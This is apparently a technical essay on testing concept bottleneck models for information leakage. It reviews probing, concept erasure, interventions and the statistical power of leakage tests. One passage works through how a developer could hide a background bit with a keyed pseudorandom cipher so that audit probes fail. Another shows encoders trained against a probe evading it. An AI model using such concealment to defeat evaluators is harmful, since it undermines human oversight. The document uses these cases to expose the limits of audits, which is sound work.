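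Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, swapped whole components instead of activations. They jointly trained five CBMs from different random starts, then paired each model's encoder with the other models' task heads. One experiment varied the concept-loss weight λ on drawings of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes.

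| λ | Task accuracy with own head | Task accuracy with another model's head | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With a low λ, each encoder represented information in a way that only its own head could use. This is direct evidence that the heads relied on something other than the named concepts. But concept accuracy was close to 50%, so an ordinary accuracy check would also have revealed a problem with these models. The experiment doesn't include the harder case of a model that predicts the concepts accurately but has extra information in its scores.

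On CUB, with λ = 1, switching heads lowered species accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable. We would also expect a small drop if all five encoders leaked in the same way. Training on labels that are constant within a species encourages every encoder to encode species identity in the same form, so a head trained on one encoder's scores could use the information leaked in another's.

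They also gave each CUB head the true concept values in a scrambled order, and accuracy fell from at least 98% to 0.5%, which is chance. The heads therefore depend on which concepts are present. Because this test used true values, it doesn't show what the heads do with extra information in the soft scores.

### Correcting the concepts

Another test is to overwrite the predicted scores with the true concept values, which erases any other information the scores carried. In an example from Debole and colleagues, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its "young" unit because the name helps to predict that the person is male. Correcting the "young" score also removes the information about the team.

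Overwriting a score corrects mistakes as well as deleting extra information, which can hide the model's reliance on leaked information. If the corrections raise task accuracy by 10 percentage points and the deletion lowers it by 6, accuracy still rises by 4 points. A fall in accuracy is better evidence of reliance, but it could also happen because the new scores are outside the range used in training. A head trained on scores between 0.05 and 0.95 has never received a 0 or a 1, and may perform poorly on them even if nothing has leaked.

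The tester can separate these effects by first giving the frozen head the shuffled scores suggested earlier as a zero-leakage baseline. Shuffling preserves each unit's accuracy and usual range, so a fall in task accuracy must come from losing the extra information, including any links between units. The tester can then substitute the true values and measure how much the corrections add to task accuracy.

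Head B shows why such a fall matters to users. After someone changes every web-footed bird's score to 1, the head gives each of them a 0.73 probability of being a duck, whatever the background. If the ducks in this collection are the web-footed birds on water, this accurate correction makes the predictions worse.

### Removing the probed direction

Elazar and colleagues' approach seems to offer a more selective test. In its linear version, the tester trains a linear probe for the background, with weights w, and removes the component of the activations z that lies along w:

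z′ = z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w

They repeat this with new probes until none can predict the background, then check whether the task predictions have changed.

This works only if the probe's direction represents the background and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it often doesn't, because a probe may give weight to features that merely correlate with its target, even if the target's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

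An invented example with two activations illustrates the problem. One activation depends on the background, and the other separates two species, A and B. The task head uses only the species activation and labels a bird A if that activation is positive.

| Photograph | Share | Background activation | Species activation | Species activation after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on water | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
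| B on water | 10% | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| A on land | 10% | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| B on land | 40% | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The background activation alone separates water from land perfectly. But a linear probe trained to maximize the margin between the two groups weights both activations equally, because this widens the margin from 1 to about 1.4. Removing that direction sets the species activation to zero for 80% of the photographs. The head then does no better than chance on those photographs, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. A tester would wrongly conclude that the head had been using the background.

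Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained language classifiers. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a given property, so the classifiers could not have used it. In one dataset, the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". Removing the property should have made no difference, but accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation between the task and the property that they tried, except zero.

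Stopping the removal early can make the classifier depend more on the property being removed. In an artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words, the property was sentence length, and the two labels matched in 80% of examples. When the classifier's accuracy first dropped during the removal, changing the sentence length shifted its predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal began. The procedure had mixed length into the features that the classifier used.

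The problem is probably worse in a CBM, because the activations are supposed to encode concepts that often correlate with the probe's target. A probe trained to predict background from the raw scores will partly detect webbed feet, and removing its direction will damage the "webbed feet" score. Subtracting each unit's average score for the true concept value before training the probe should reduce this problem, although other leaked information can still correlate with the background.

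Kumar and colleagues recommend running any removal method on a classifier known not to use the property. For a CBM, the tester could train a second task head only on photographs with land behind the bird, then apply the same removal. If that head's predictions change about as much as the original head's, the tester can't conclude from the removal that the original head uses the background.

### When the displayed scores do not account for the prediction

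In embedding models, the head may rely on information that the displayed scores do not contain. Saralajew and colleagues compared each model's own head with a linear probe on the displayed scores, measuring the accuracy of both on CUB. With labels for individual photographs, the probe identified the species correctly 52.2% of the time, 15.3 percentage points less often than an embedding model's head. With one set of labels per species, the gap was 7.2 points.

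The ordinary CBM had gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points. Its head receives only the concept scores, so these gaps probably reflect differences in how the head and the probe were trained, and they roughly indicate the method's error. Compared with them, the 15-point gap is strong evidence that the embedding model's head relies on hidden information, and the 7-point gap is weaker evidence.

Changing the image can support the same conclusion. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, such as the wing for a wing colour. The embedding model's concept score fell by only 0.034 on average, compared with 0.017 for a blur in a random place, yet 19.4% of species predictions changed. Some predictions might change wherever the blur fell, but almost nothing in the displayed scores indicated why they had changed. The earlier experiment with planted background shades used the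 image in a similar way.

Even a score that responds to the image may respond to the wrong part of it. In the patch-based CBM from the same study, the researchers could trace each score to the patch that produced it. With one set of labels per species, the patch was close to the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model often used the head as evidence for the body. With labels for individual photographs, these figures were 59% and 46%. A user who corrects the wing score after looking at a bird's wing may therefore be overruling evidence from its head.

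### The case against leakage and the case for it

Researchers who want to eliminate leakage argue that it makes explanations and interventions untrustworthy. If the "webbed feet" score also encodes the background, a user who reads it doesn't know what the head is responding to, and a user who corrects it may delete information the head needs. Good evidence supports this, including Parisini and colleagues' finding that models with higher leakage scores lose more accuracy under intervention.

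Espinosa Zarlenga replies that leakage need not have these effects and that practical models often require it. If the named concepts can't determine the species, a model restricted to them can't be accurate. His two conditions for benign leakage can be stated exactly. For a CBM with extra, unnamed units Z, concept scores Ĉ, true concepts C, input X and task label Y, they are:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
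- Localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means all the concepts except concept i. In words, the extra units hold everything the input reveals about the task beyond the concepts, and each concept's contribution stays in its own score.

To encourage both, he adds an intervention loss to training, the task loss computed with true values in place of all the concept scores. On CUB with 22 concepts, several leaky designs trained in the usual way gained nothing from interventions. These included joint logit models, embedding models trained without random interventions, and the hybrid with 500 unnamed units. With the intervention loss, correcting concepts improved the accuracy of all of them. Before any corrections, the hybrid was still about 26 percentage points more accurate than the independently trained CBM.

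On a version of AwA2 with only 9 of the 85 attributes, correcting more concepts still made joint sigmoid models trained with the intervention loss less accurate. These models can keep extra information only in the concept scores, which the corrections overwrite.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that benign leakage doesn't make explanations worse by the usual measures. For each species, he listed the five bottleneck units with the largest weights in the task head. On average, the hybrid shared 4.3 of these units with the independent CBM, while two independent CBMs trained from different random starts shared 4.5. A hybrid trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.0.

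This shows that the hybrid's head gives high weight to much the same concepts. It is weaker evidence about the whole explanation, because 500 unnamed units can have a large combined effect even if none of them reaches the top five. Users can't see where the 26-point advantage comes from.

He answers that no model with an incomplete concept set can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. I think this conflates two kinds of explanation, and this is where the two sides really disagree. In a model without leakage, the concepts may not explain why the bird is a mallard, but they do explain why the model predicted "mallard", since the head received nothing else. In the hybrid, they explain neither completely. Someone who mainly wants accurate predictions that they can correct may accept that, but someone auditing a model for reliance on a protected attribute probably shouldn't.

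### Correcting only some of the concepts

Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, have since shown that sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee safe interventions. Their proof uses a model that stores information indirectly. Suppose webbed feet are a named concept and crests are not, and each occurs independently in half of the birds. The model's "webbed feet" prediction is wrong for 1% of birds. Its one extra unit records whether that prediction matches the presence or absence of a crest, so the head can recover the crest by combining the unit with the prediction.

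When a user corrects a wrong "webbed feet" value, the extra unit doesn't change, so the comparison gives the wrong answer about the crest. If the task is to predict a number equal to 1 for webbed feet plus 10 for a crest, the correction turns an error of 1 into an error of 10. Correcting every such mistake raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1, even though localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits.

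This shows that the two conditions are not enough, but it is weaker evidence against the training method, because the intervention loss measures the error after correction and would heavily penalise this model. Espinosa Zarlenga had also warned that properties of the activations can't guarantee that interventions work, because interventions also depend on the head.

The intervention loss has a more practical weakness, because it covers only the case where someone corrects every concept, and real users will correct a few. Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on CUB, using the original annotations for individual photographs. They chose 80 sets of 50 concepts that left different amounts of information about the species unexplained. For each set, they trained three hybrids with 32 unnamed units: one without intervention losses, one with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, and one with an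 additional loss that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and recorded the average task loss on the test photographs.

Correcting all 50 concepts raised the task loss by 0.0198 without intervention losses but lowered it by 0.0019 with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss. Even with that loss, in 91.2% of the orders in which concepts were corrected, the task loss rose above its starting value at some intermediate point. The additional loss reduced this to 51.4%. Species accuracy was about 78% in all three cases. Corrections also tended to do more harm when the concept set explained less about the species.

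The 91.2% counts any rise above one hundred-millionth, so it makes the problem sound worse than it is. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, the largest rise at an intermediate point averaged 0.0054, which corresponds to lowering the probability of the correct species by about 0.5%. The additional loss cut this average to 0.0004. Both figures are averages over all the test photographs, so a correction could do much more harm to an individual prediction.

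The benefit of intervening was just as small. Checking and correcting all 50 concepts barely improved the model with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, though these interventions still count as safe by the study's definition. The unnamed units probably supplied most of what the head needed, and the annotations used as corrections contain many mistakes.

Espinosa Zarlenga's own CUB experiments gave more encouraging results, but they used one set of labels per species. Saralajew and colleagues found that those labels match the annotations for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. When a user "corrects" a concept to its species-level value, they may be giving the head information about the species that the photograph doesn't show. So part of the improvement may come from the labels rather than from the model's ability to use a person's observations.

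If people will correct a model's concepts by hand, a tester should correct the few concepts that users are most likely to check, using values that a person could read from the input. The tester should report both the average change in task loss and the share of individual predictions that go from right to wrong.

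## Why a failed probe does not show that the information is absent

When a probe for the background does no better than a classifier that has only the true concepts, the result shows only that this probe, trained on these examples, did not find the background in the bottleneck. The bottleneck may still carry it. Showing that the information is absent would require ruling out every possible classifier, while a single classifier that works is enough to show that it is present.

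### What a failed probe's loss implies

Let Y be the target label and Z the activations. Write p(Y | Z) for the true probability of the label given the activations, and q(Y | Z) for the probability that the probe assigns. The probe's expected cross-entropy on new examples is

E[−log₂ q(Y | Z)] = E[−log₂ p(Y | Z)] + E[log₂ (p(Y | Z) / q(Y | Z))] = H(Y | Z) + D

The term D is the probe's own error, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. Since mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y | Z), it follows that

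I(Y; Z) = [H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe] + D

A tester can estimate the part in brackets but doesn't know D, so the bracketed part is only a lower bound on the information. Suppose the label has an entropy of 1 bit. If the probe's loss is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the label. If its loss is 1 bit, they carry at least 0 bits, which was certain before the experiment. The activations might hold nothing, or they might hold the full bit and the probe missed it. A broken probe that gives every photograph a probability of one half would have the same loss.

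Conditional probing involves two such errors. Pimentel and colleagues derive the equivalent of

measured gain = true gain + D(baseline) − D(larger probe)

where the larger probe receives both the true concepts and the activations. If the baseline is perfect, the measured gain is a lower bound on the leakage. A measured gain of zero then means that the larger probe missed exactly as much as there was to find, which could be nothing or a great deal.

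### Linear probes after linear erasure

Some probes fail because no classifier of their type could succeed. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the label.

The proof in one direction is short. A linear classifier's average output over the examples with a given label equals its output for their average activations. Because cross-entropy is convex in that output, the average loss on those examples can't be lower than the loss at their average activations. If all the labels share the same average, the classifier can't do better than it would if it received that average as input every time.

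Other classifiers may succeed where one probe fails. Suppose that web-footed birds photographed against land all have a "webbed feet" score of 0.90, while those photographed against water score 0.80 or 1.00 equally often. The average score is 0.90 for both backgrounds, so a linear probe learns nothing, but a probe with cut-offs at 0.85 and 0.95 is always right. Single cut-offs failed on the hand-made impure scores in a similar way.

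Belrose and colleagues use their result to remove a label on purpose. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, and for a yes/no label it removes at most one direction. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied it to the outputs of four image networks, each with 768 numbers per image. They used 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA face photographs, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and erasing the other. They then tried to recover the erased attribute:

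| Probe | AUROC, range over the four networks |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the images used to fit the erasure | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new images | 0.538–0.554 |
| Linear or small neural network, whichever did better in validation, on new images and given the task label | 0.860–0.900 |

The first row is not evidence that the information is absent, because the erasure guarantees that result on those images. If a developer erases the background from concept vectors and a linear probe then fails to detect it in the vectors for the same photographs, this confirms only that the erasure was computed correctly.

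He and colleagues also show that comparing with the wrong baseline can hide leakage. They took chest X-ray embeddings meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung and erased whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The erased embeddings still leaked this information. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attack that received both the embeddings and the diagnosis predicted a tube with an AUROC of 0.771, where guessing would give 0.5. Comparing the embeddings alone with the diagnosis alone would miss this leakage, because the best attack on the erased embeddings reached only 0.804, while the diagnosis reached 0.886. For a CBM, the equivalent mistake is to compare a probe on the activations alone with one on the true concepts.

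Nonlinear erasure makes failed probes harder to interpret. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out that earlier nonlinear erasure methods leave it unclear whether an attribute is gone or just harder to recover. They prove that their method removes the attribute completely under ideal conditions, but training may not reach those conditions. When they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a new classifier recovered it with about 56% accuracy, close to chance. This is encouraging, but the result covers only the classifiers they tried, and a different one might recover more.

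### Black and white, or mine and yours

A probe can also fail because the tester's labels use different categories from the network's. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, the network that Garg reanalysed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which players take turns placing black or white discs and flip the discs they surround. The network received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules.

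Li and colleagues probed each layer for whether each square was black, white or empty. In the version trained on 20 million random games, linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, only a little better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

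Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

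The network did represent the board linearly, but it encoded pieces as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. "Mine" means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones, so a direction that separates "mine" from "yours" does not distinguish black from white over a whole game.

About 53% of the squares were empty in the original experiment, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probe's accuracy was 75.0%, so it had probably learned almost nothing about colour, even though the colours could be read from the activations by keeping track of whose turn it was.

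Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network used this representation. When they pushed the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a disc, the predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors against the altered board, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged. A tester with only linear probes and the obvious labels would have missed information that the network used to predict moves.

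The same thing could happen in a concept bottleneck. Suppose that birds on water are in plain view, while grass partly hides the birds on land. The "webbed feet" unit might then be more confident when the background is water, whatever kind of feet the bird has. Suppose also that the four kinds of photograph are equally common:

| Photograph | Score | Score − 0.8 × true concept |
|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet, water behind | 0.95 | 0.15 |
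| Webbed feet, land behind | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| No webbed feet, water behind | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No webbed feet, land behind | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both backgrounds have an average score of 0.5, and half the birds on each have webbed feet. By the theorem about averages, a linear probe for the background must fail, even if it also receives the true concept. But if the tester relabels the photographs by whether the background suits the feet (water for web-footed birds, land for the others), the last column is 0.15 for every match and 0.05 for every mismatch, so the same linear probe is always right.

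Testers can't be expected to think of every relabelling, but in this example they could also find the background with a separate linear probe for each value of the concept, or with a nonlinear probe on the score and the concept together.

### Training against a probe

Some developers try to keep a label out of the activations by training the encoder to make a probe for that label fail. The probe's failure at the end of training is then poor evidence that the information is absent, because the encoder was trained against that particular probe.

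Elazar and Goldberg, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this with tweets. They trained a network to predict a tweet's sentiment while a second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the writer's race from the network's internal representation. The race labels were estimates based on location and wording. Each training step updated the adversary to improve its predictions, and gave the encoder, which produces the representation, the opposite of the update that would have helped the adversary. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

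After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, so the removal seemed complete. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same tweets. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% accuracy on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary, accuracy had been 64.5%. Adversarial training had therefore removed some of the information, but far less than the adversary's score suggested. For another task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, a new classifier recovered race with 63.1% accuracy.

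The new classifier likely succeeded where the adversary failed because it trained on a frozen encoder, while the adversary trained on one that kept changing. The encoder only had to hide the attributes from the adversary's current weights, and it could change again before the adversary adapted. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, since new classifiers also recovered the attributes from the tweets used in the adversarial training. Making the adversary larger did not help with race and sentiment, but using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%.

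When a concept bottleneck model's training loss includes a penalty based on a probe or a leakage score, a low penalty doesn't show that the information is absent. The encoder can lower the penalty by removing the information or by encoding it in a way the penalty doesn't measure. Belrose and colleagues raise a similar concern that networks trained under linear erasure might learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly. Evaluators should therefore freeze the model and then train new probes on it, including types that the developer didn't train against.

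### Too few examples

A probe of the right type may still fail because it has too little training data. Suppose the activations fall into many equally common clusters, and each cluster occurs with only one background, with no pattern from one cluster to the next. The activations then determine the background, but a probe can learn it only for clusters in its training data.

With 10,000 clusters, 5,000 training photographs would cover about 39% of them, and guessing on the rest would bring the probe's accuracy to about 70%. With a million clusters, the same number of photographs would cover 0.5% of them, and the accuracy would be 50.2%. Accuracy measured on 5,000 test photographs has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the tester couldn't distinguish this result from guessing, even though the layer carries a full bit of information.

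Small datasets also make it hard to choose the right probe. In the chest X-ray experiment, He and colleagues had between one and nine validation images that showed a tube but no collapsed lung. These were too few to compare probes among patients with the same diagnosis, so they chose the probe with the best overall performance, which was sometimes logistic regression. For two of the three image networks, the chosen probes had AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648 among patients with the same diagnosis, while the neural network probe would have given 0.723 and 0.731.

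Pimentel and colleagues also blame limited training data for the languages in which BERT seemed to carry less information about parts of speech than fixed word vectors did. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because BERT carried an estimated 0.14 bits more than the fixed vectors in Marathi, with only 2,997 training words, but 0.06 bits less in Finnish, with 162,584. The number of examples a probe needs depends on the representation, and a tester rarely knows that number in advance.

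A different limit applies to measuring the total amount of information in a layer. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns N examples into a lower bound on mutual information and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the data come from. They prove that, with at least 50 examples and a probability of at least 96%, such a method returns no more than

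2 ln N + 5 nats

The limit on how much information can be certified, converted at about 1.44 bits per nat, is about 34 bits for the 11,788 photographs in CUB and 47 bits for a million photographs. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion photographs. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the information.

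The proof uses the same reasoning as the birthday problem. If there are many more than N² equally likely values, a sample of N will probably contain no repeats. The sample then looks the same whether there are a few times N² possible values or infinitely many. A method that has to be right in both cases can't report more information than the smaller number allows, which is about ln N², or 2 ln N.

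This theorem applies to claims about the total information in a layer. If an embedding model passes on hundreds of bits about each photograph, no method that works for every distribution can certify that from a dataset of ordinary size, so a low certified figure may reflect the size of the dataset more than the information in the layer. The theorem doesn't explain why a probe for the background fails, because a yes/no label has at most 1 bit of entropy, and even the species of a CUB bird has at most 7.6 bits, both well below the limit.

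### A bit that no efficient probe can read

Sometimes even unlimited data would not help a probe, because finding the information takes too much computation. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish their outputs from random bits. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern encryption assumes that they do.

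Suppose that an encoder wants for nothing in concept accuracy, and that its developer has also made it hide the background. Let b be 1 for water and 0 for land, and let r stand for all the activations except one stored bit, s. The encoder has a built-in 128-bit key k, uses it to compute a pseudorandom bit F_k(r), and stores

s = b ⊕ F_k(r)

The operation ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The bit s could be stored many decimal places into one concept score, where it would hardly affect the concept loss.

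Anyone with the key can recover the background by computing s ⊕ F_k(r). Since the key is a fixed part of the model, the activations determine the background, so H(Y | Z) is zero. Without the key, s looks like the background bit reversed at random half the time. Each labelled photograph reveals F_k(r) for its own r but gives no usable clue to its value for any other r. If r almost never repeats and the activations hold no other clue to the background, an efficient probe will stay at about 50% accuracy, with a loss of about 1 bit.

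The difficulty is the amount of computation required, not the amount of data. In principle, 200 labelled photographs are enough to identify the key, because there are only 2¹²⁸ keys and a wrong one would match all 200 labels with a probability of about 1 in 2²⁰⁰. But trying every key would take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

The probe fails even when it has enough capacity. A large enough neural network can compute F_k, so the family of such networks includes a perfect decoder. The information therefore counts as usable under the definition by Xu and colleagues, which refers to the best member of the family. But training has no practical way to find that member. The measured loss is that of the probe training found, and it can be higher than the best member's loss.

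Belrose and colleagues mention the possibility of such a cipher when discussing the limits of erasure. They conjecture that no practical method can edit activations to hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier while leaving the rest intact, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a cipher by chance, because nothing in the loss rewards it. The example is mainly relevant when a developer has a reason to deceive the tester, but it also shows that no general-purpose probe can rule out every encoding.

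### Why real-valued layers keep almost everything

A soft bottleneck can hold far more information than probes can find, even without a cipher, because its scores are real numbers, which can carry unlimited detail. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that a deterministic deep network's output has infinite mutual information with its input if the input is continuous. Roughly, each additional decimal place of the output narrows down the input further.

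A unit can carry infinite information about its input without carrying all of it. For example, a unit that computed only the average brightness of a continuous image would satisfy the theorem, but many different images would share the same value. In a finite collection of photographs, however, even one score may be enough to tell them all apart, in which case it holds all the information in the input. Pimentel and colleagues make this argument for language models.

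Limited numerical precision makes little difference. The common 32-bit format has about 8.4 million values between 0.5 and 1. If one unit's scores for the 11,788 CUB photographs were drawn uniformly at random from these values, only about eight pairs of photographs would share a score. Any two photographs would be very unlikely to match on a second, independent unit as well, and a CUB model usually has 112 units.

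For such a collection, the mutual information between the photographs and the activations is the logarithm of the number of photographs, or 13.5 bits for CUB. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes that this figure stays the same throughout training, whatever the network's weights. It therefore can't distinguish a model that leaks from one that doesn't. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) calls estimating this quantity in deterministic networks an ill-posed problem. Published estimates differ from the true value because the estimator ignores fine differences, so they mostly describe how the activations are spread out at the scale it can detect.

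We learn nothing by testing a soft bottleneck for strict absence, because we already know that some information beyond the concepts remains. To meet the condition of Almudévar and colleagues, I(Z; X | C) = 0, a deterministic unit would have to give exactly the same score to every photograph with the same concept value, and trained networks don't do this. Information is certain to disappear only where the model gives different inputs the same output, for example by rounding scores or replacing negative values with zero.

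Researchers who study whether language models preserve their inputs face the same choice of standard. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that these models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, and instead counts a model as invertible if someone can find, in practice, a function that recovers the input.

### When unreadable information does not matter

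If the practical standard is right, information that no feasible reader can extract may do no harm. Pimentel and colleagues lean toward this standard. They show that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the representation that wasn't already true of the input, so they recommend that researchers study how easy information is to extract.

A good argument for this view is that the task head is also a reader of the activations. If its predictions varied with the background among birds with the same concepts, anyone could use the head as a probe for the background. So if no feasible reader can learn anything about the background, the head's predictions can't depend on it to any noticeable degree. Belrose and colleagues make the same inference, but only if the family of probes is expressive enough compared with the model.

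I think the argument is right, but it concerns every feasible reader, and a failed experiment concerns only the probes that were tested. The model's own head might do better than those probes, because during joint training it may have learned to decode activations that a new network of the same design can't learn to decode. In the pseudorandom example, a head with the key could use the background in every prediction while every probe on the activations failed. Probing the head's outputs, or comparing its predictions for photographs with identical true concepts, would reveal this.

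Outsiders may also have advantages. Someone who can run the encoder can feed it as many labelled photographs as they can collect, and a probe trained on five million examples may find a leak that one trained on 5,000 missed. In the setting that He and colleagues consider, a hospital that receives shared embeddings already knows its own patients' medical histories and can use them to train a probe that predicts the histories of other patients. Anyone who keeps a copy of the activations can also try again later with better methods. Linear probes failed on Othello-GPT at first, but less than a year later researchers found labels that made them work.

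Ignoring information that probes cannot read is therefore easiest to justify when the activations never leave the system and the head learned only from true concept values. Such a head had no chance to learn to read extra information encoded in the activations, and a tester can check its outputs directly. Ignoring that information is hardest to justify when a developer publishes the activations, because anyone with a copy could later extract what the tester's probes missed.

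## What can support a claim that little information leaks

Probes that find nothing do not, by themselves, set a limit on how much information a layer could hold. A tester can set one for the chosen labels and probes by measuring the smallest leak the test would have detected. Building the layer to hold only a fixed number of bits beyond the named concepts sets a limit that applies to all labels and any possible probe, but that number is often too large to be reassuring.

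### The smallest leak a test can find

The power of a statistical test is roughly the probability that it detects a true effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that low power is widespread in language-processing research. A tester can work out the power of a probing experiment before training any probe.

Suppose the target label is balanced and the true concepts give no clue to it, so guessing is right half the time. With 2,000 test photographs, the accuracy of a guessing probe has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000), or 1.1 percentage points. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a probe counts as better than guessing if its measured accuracy exceeds 51.8%, which is 1.645 standard errors above 50%. To detect a probe that beats guessing 80% of the time, the test needs the probe's true accuracy to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, which puts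 the detection limit at about 52.8%. Four times as many test photographs would lower the limit to 51.4%.

A leak can be total for some photographs and still fall below the limit. Suppose the layer reveals the background completely in 4% of photographs and not at all in the rest. The best possible probe classifies that 4% correctly and, on average, half of the rest, so its accuracy is 52%. The test misses this leak 44% of the time.

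Accuracy is a poor measure of such a leak, because chance variation in 1,920 guesses can hide the 80 certain answers. If the probe is confident only about those 80, its average loss falls by 0.04 bits, about nine standard errors above zero. The tester can also count the confident predictions separately, using a cut-off chosen on the tuning data. The chance of getting all 80 right by luck is about 1 in 10²⁴. A real probe would do less well, because only 4% of its training photographs contain anything to learn from.

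For a conditional probe, the tester should subtract the larger classifier's loss from the baseline's loss on each photograph and test whether the average difference is above zero. The smallest average gain that this test detects 80% of the time is about 2.5 times the standard deviation of those differences, divided by the square root of the number of photographs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same kind of calculation for comparing two language models and suggests using it to decide whether a test of a fixed size is worth running.

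These figures assume that the test photographs are independent. If the photographs are split by species and the test set has only 50 species, the detection limit could be as high as 68%.

Testing many labels raises the detection limit too. With 20 labels and a 5% threshold for each, we would expect one false alarm even if nothing leaked. Dividing the threshold by 20 prevents most false alarms but raises the detection limit from 52.8% to 54.1%. Such corrections can change many conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, applied one to a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. But a stricter threshold also makes leaks harder to find, which favours the claim that little information leaks, so the report should include the uncorrected results as well.

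### Planting signals of graded strength

The 52.8% limit concerns the probe's accuracy after training. It doesn't show how strong a leak has to be before the probe learns to use it. To measure that, a tester can plant leaks of known strength in the concept scores and run the complete procedure on them:

1. Give each photograph a random yes/no label that has nothing to do with its contents.
2. Raise one unit's score slightly if the label is "yes" and lower it by the same amount if the label is "no".
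3. Train, tune, choose and test the probes exactly as for a real label.
4. Repeat with new random labels, perhaps 100 times at each strength, and record how often the procedure reports a leak.

The procedure's detection limit is the leak strength that it finds 80% of the time. The tester should also include a strength of zero, at which the procedure should find a leak in only about 5% of runs. A higher rate would mean that something in the procedure produces false alarms.

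The table gives the expected results for a simple case with 2,000 test photographs. The shift is measured in standard deviations of the unit's score among photographs with the same concept value. The calculation assumes these scores are normally distributed and independent between units. A perfect probe is given the location of the signal in advance, while the linear probe is trained on 2,000 photographs to locate it among 112 units.

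| Shift up or down | Information about the label | Best possible accuracy | Found by a perfect probe | Found by the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 bits | 52.0% | 56% | 10% |
| 0.07 | 0.004 bits | 52.8% | 80% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 0.007 bits | 54.0% | 97% | 40% |
| 0.14 | 0.014 bits | 55.6% | over 99% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 0.028 bits | 57.9% | over 99% | over 99% |

Learning from limited data doubles the smallest shift the test can detect and quadruples the smallest amount of information it can detect. A real procedure will differ from this approximation, so running the planted test is better than relying on the formula.

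The limit applies only to the form of signal that the tester planted. A linear probe may find a shift worth 0.014 bits but miss a full bit encoded in narrow slices of one score or in the exclusive-or of two scores. It makes sense to plant several forms of signal and report a limit for each.

Makonnen and colleagues graded their synthetic leaks differently. Each example had at least 500 input features. The first group of features determined the true concepts, and they added a random mixture of the others to the concept scores as the leak. They created the 30 levels by enlarging the first group, which left fewer features to leak. These levels give no detection limit because the size of each leak in bits is unknown.

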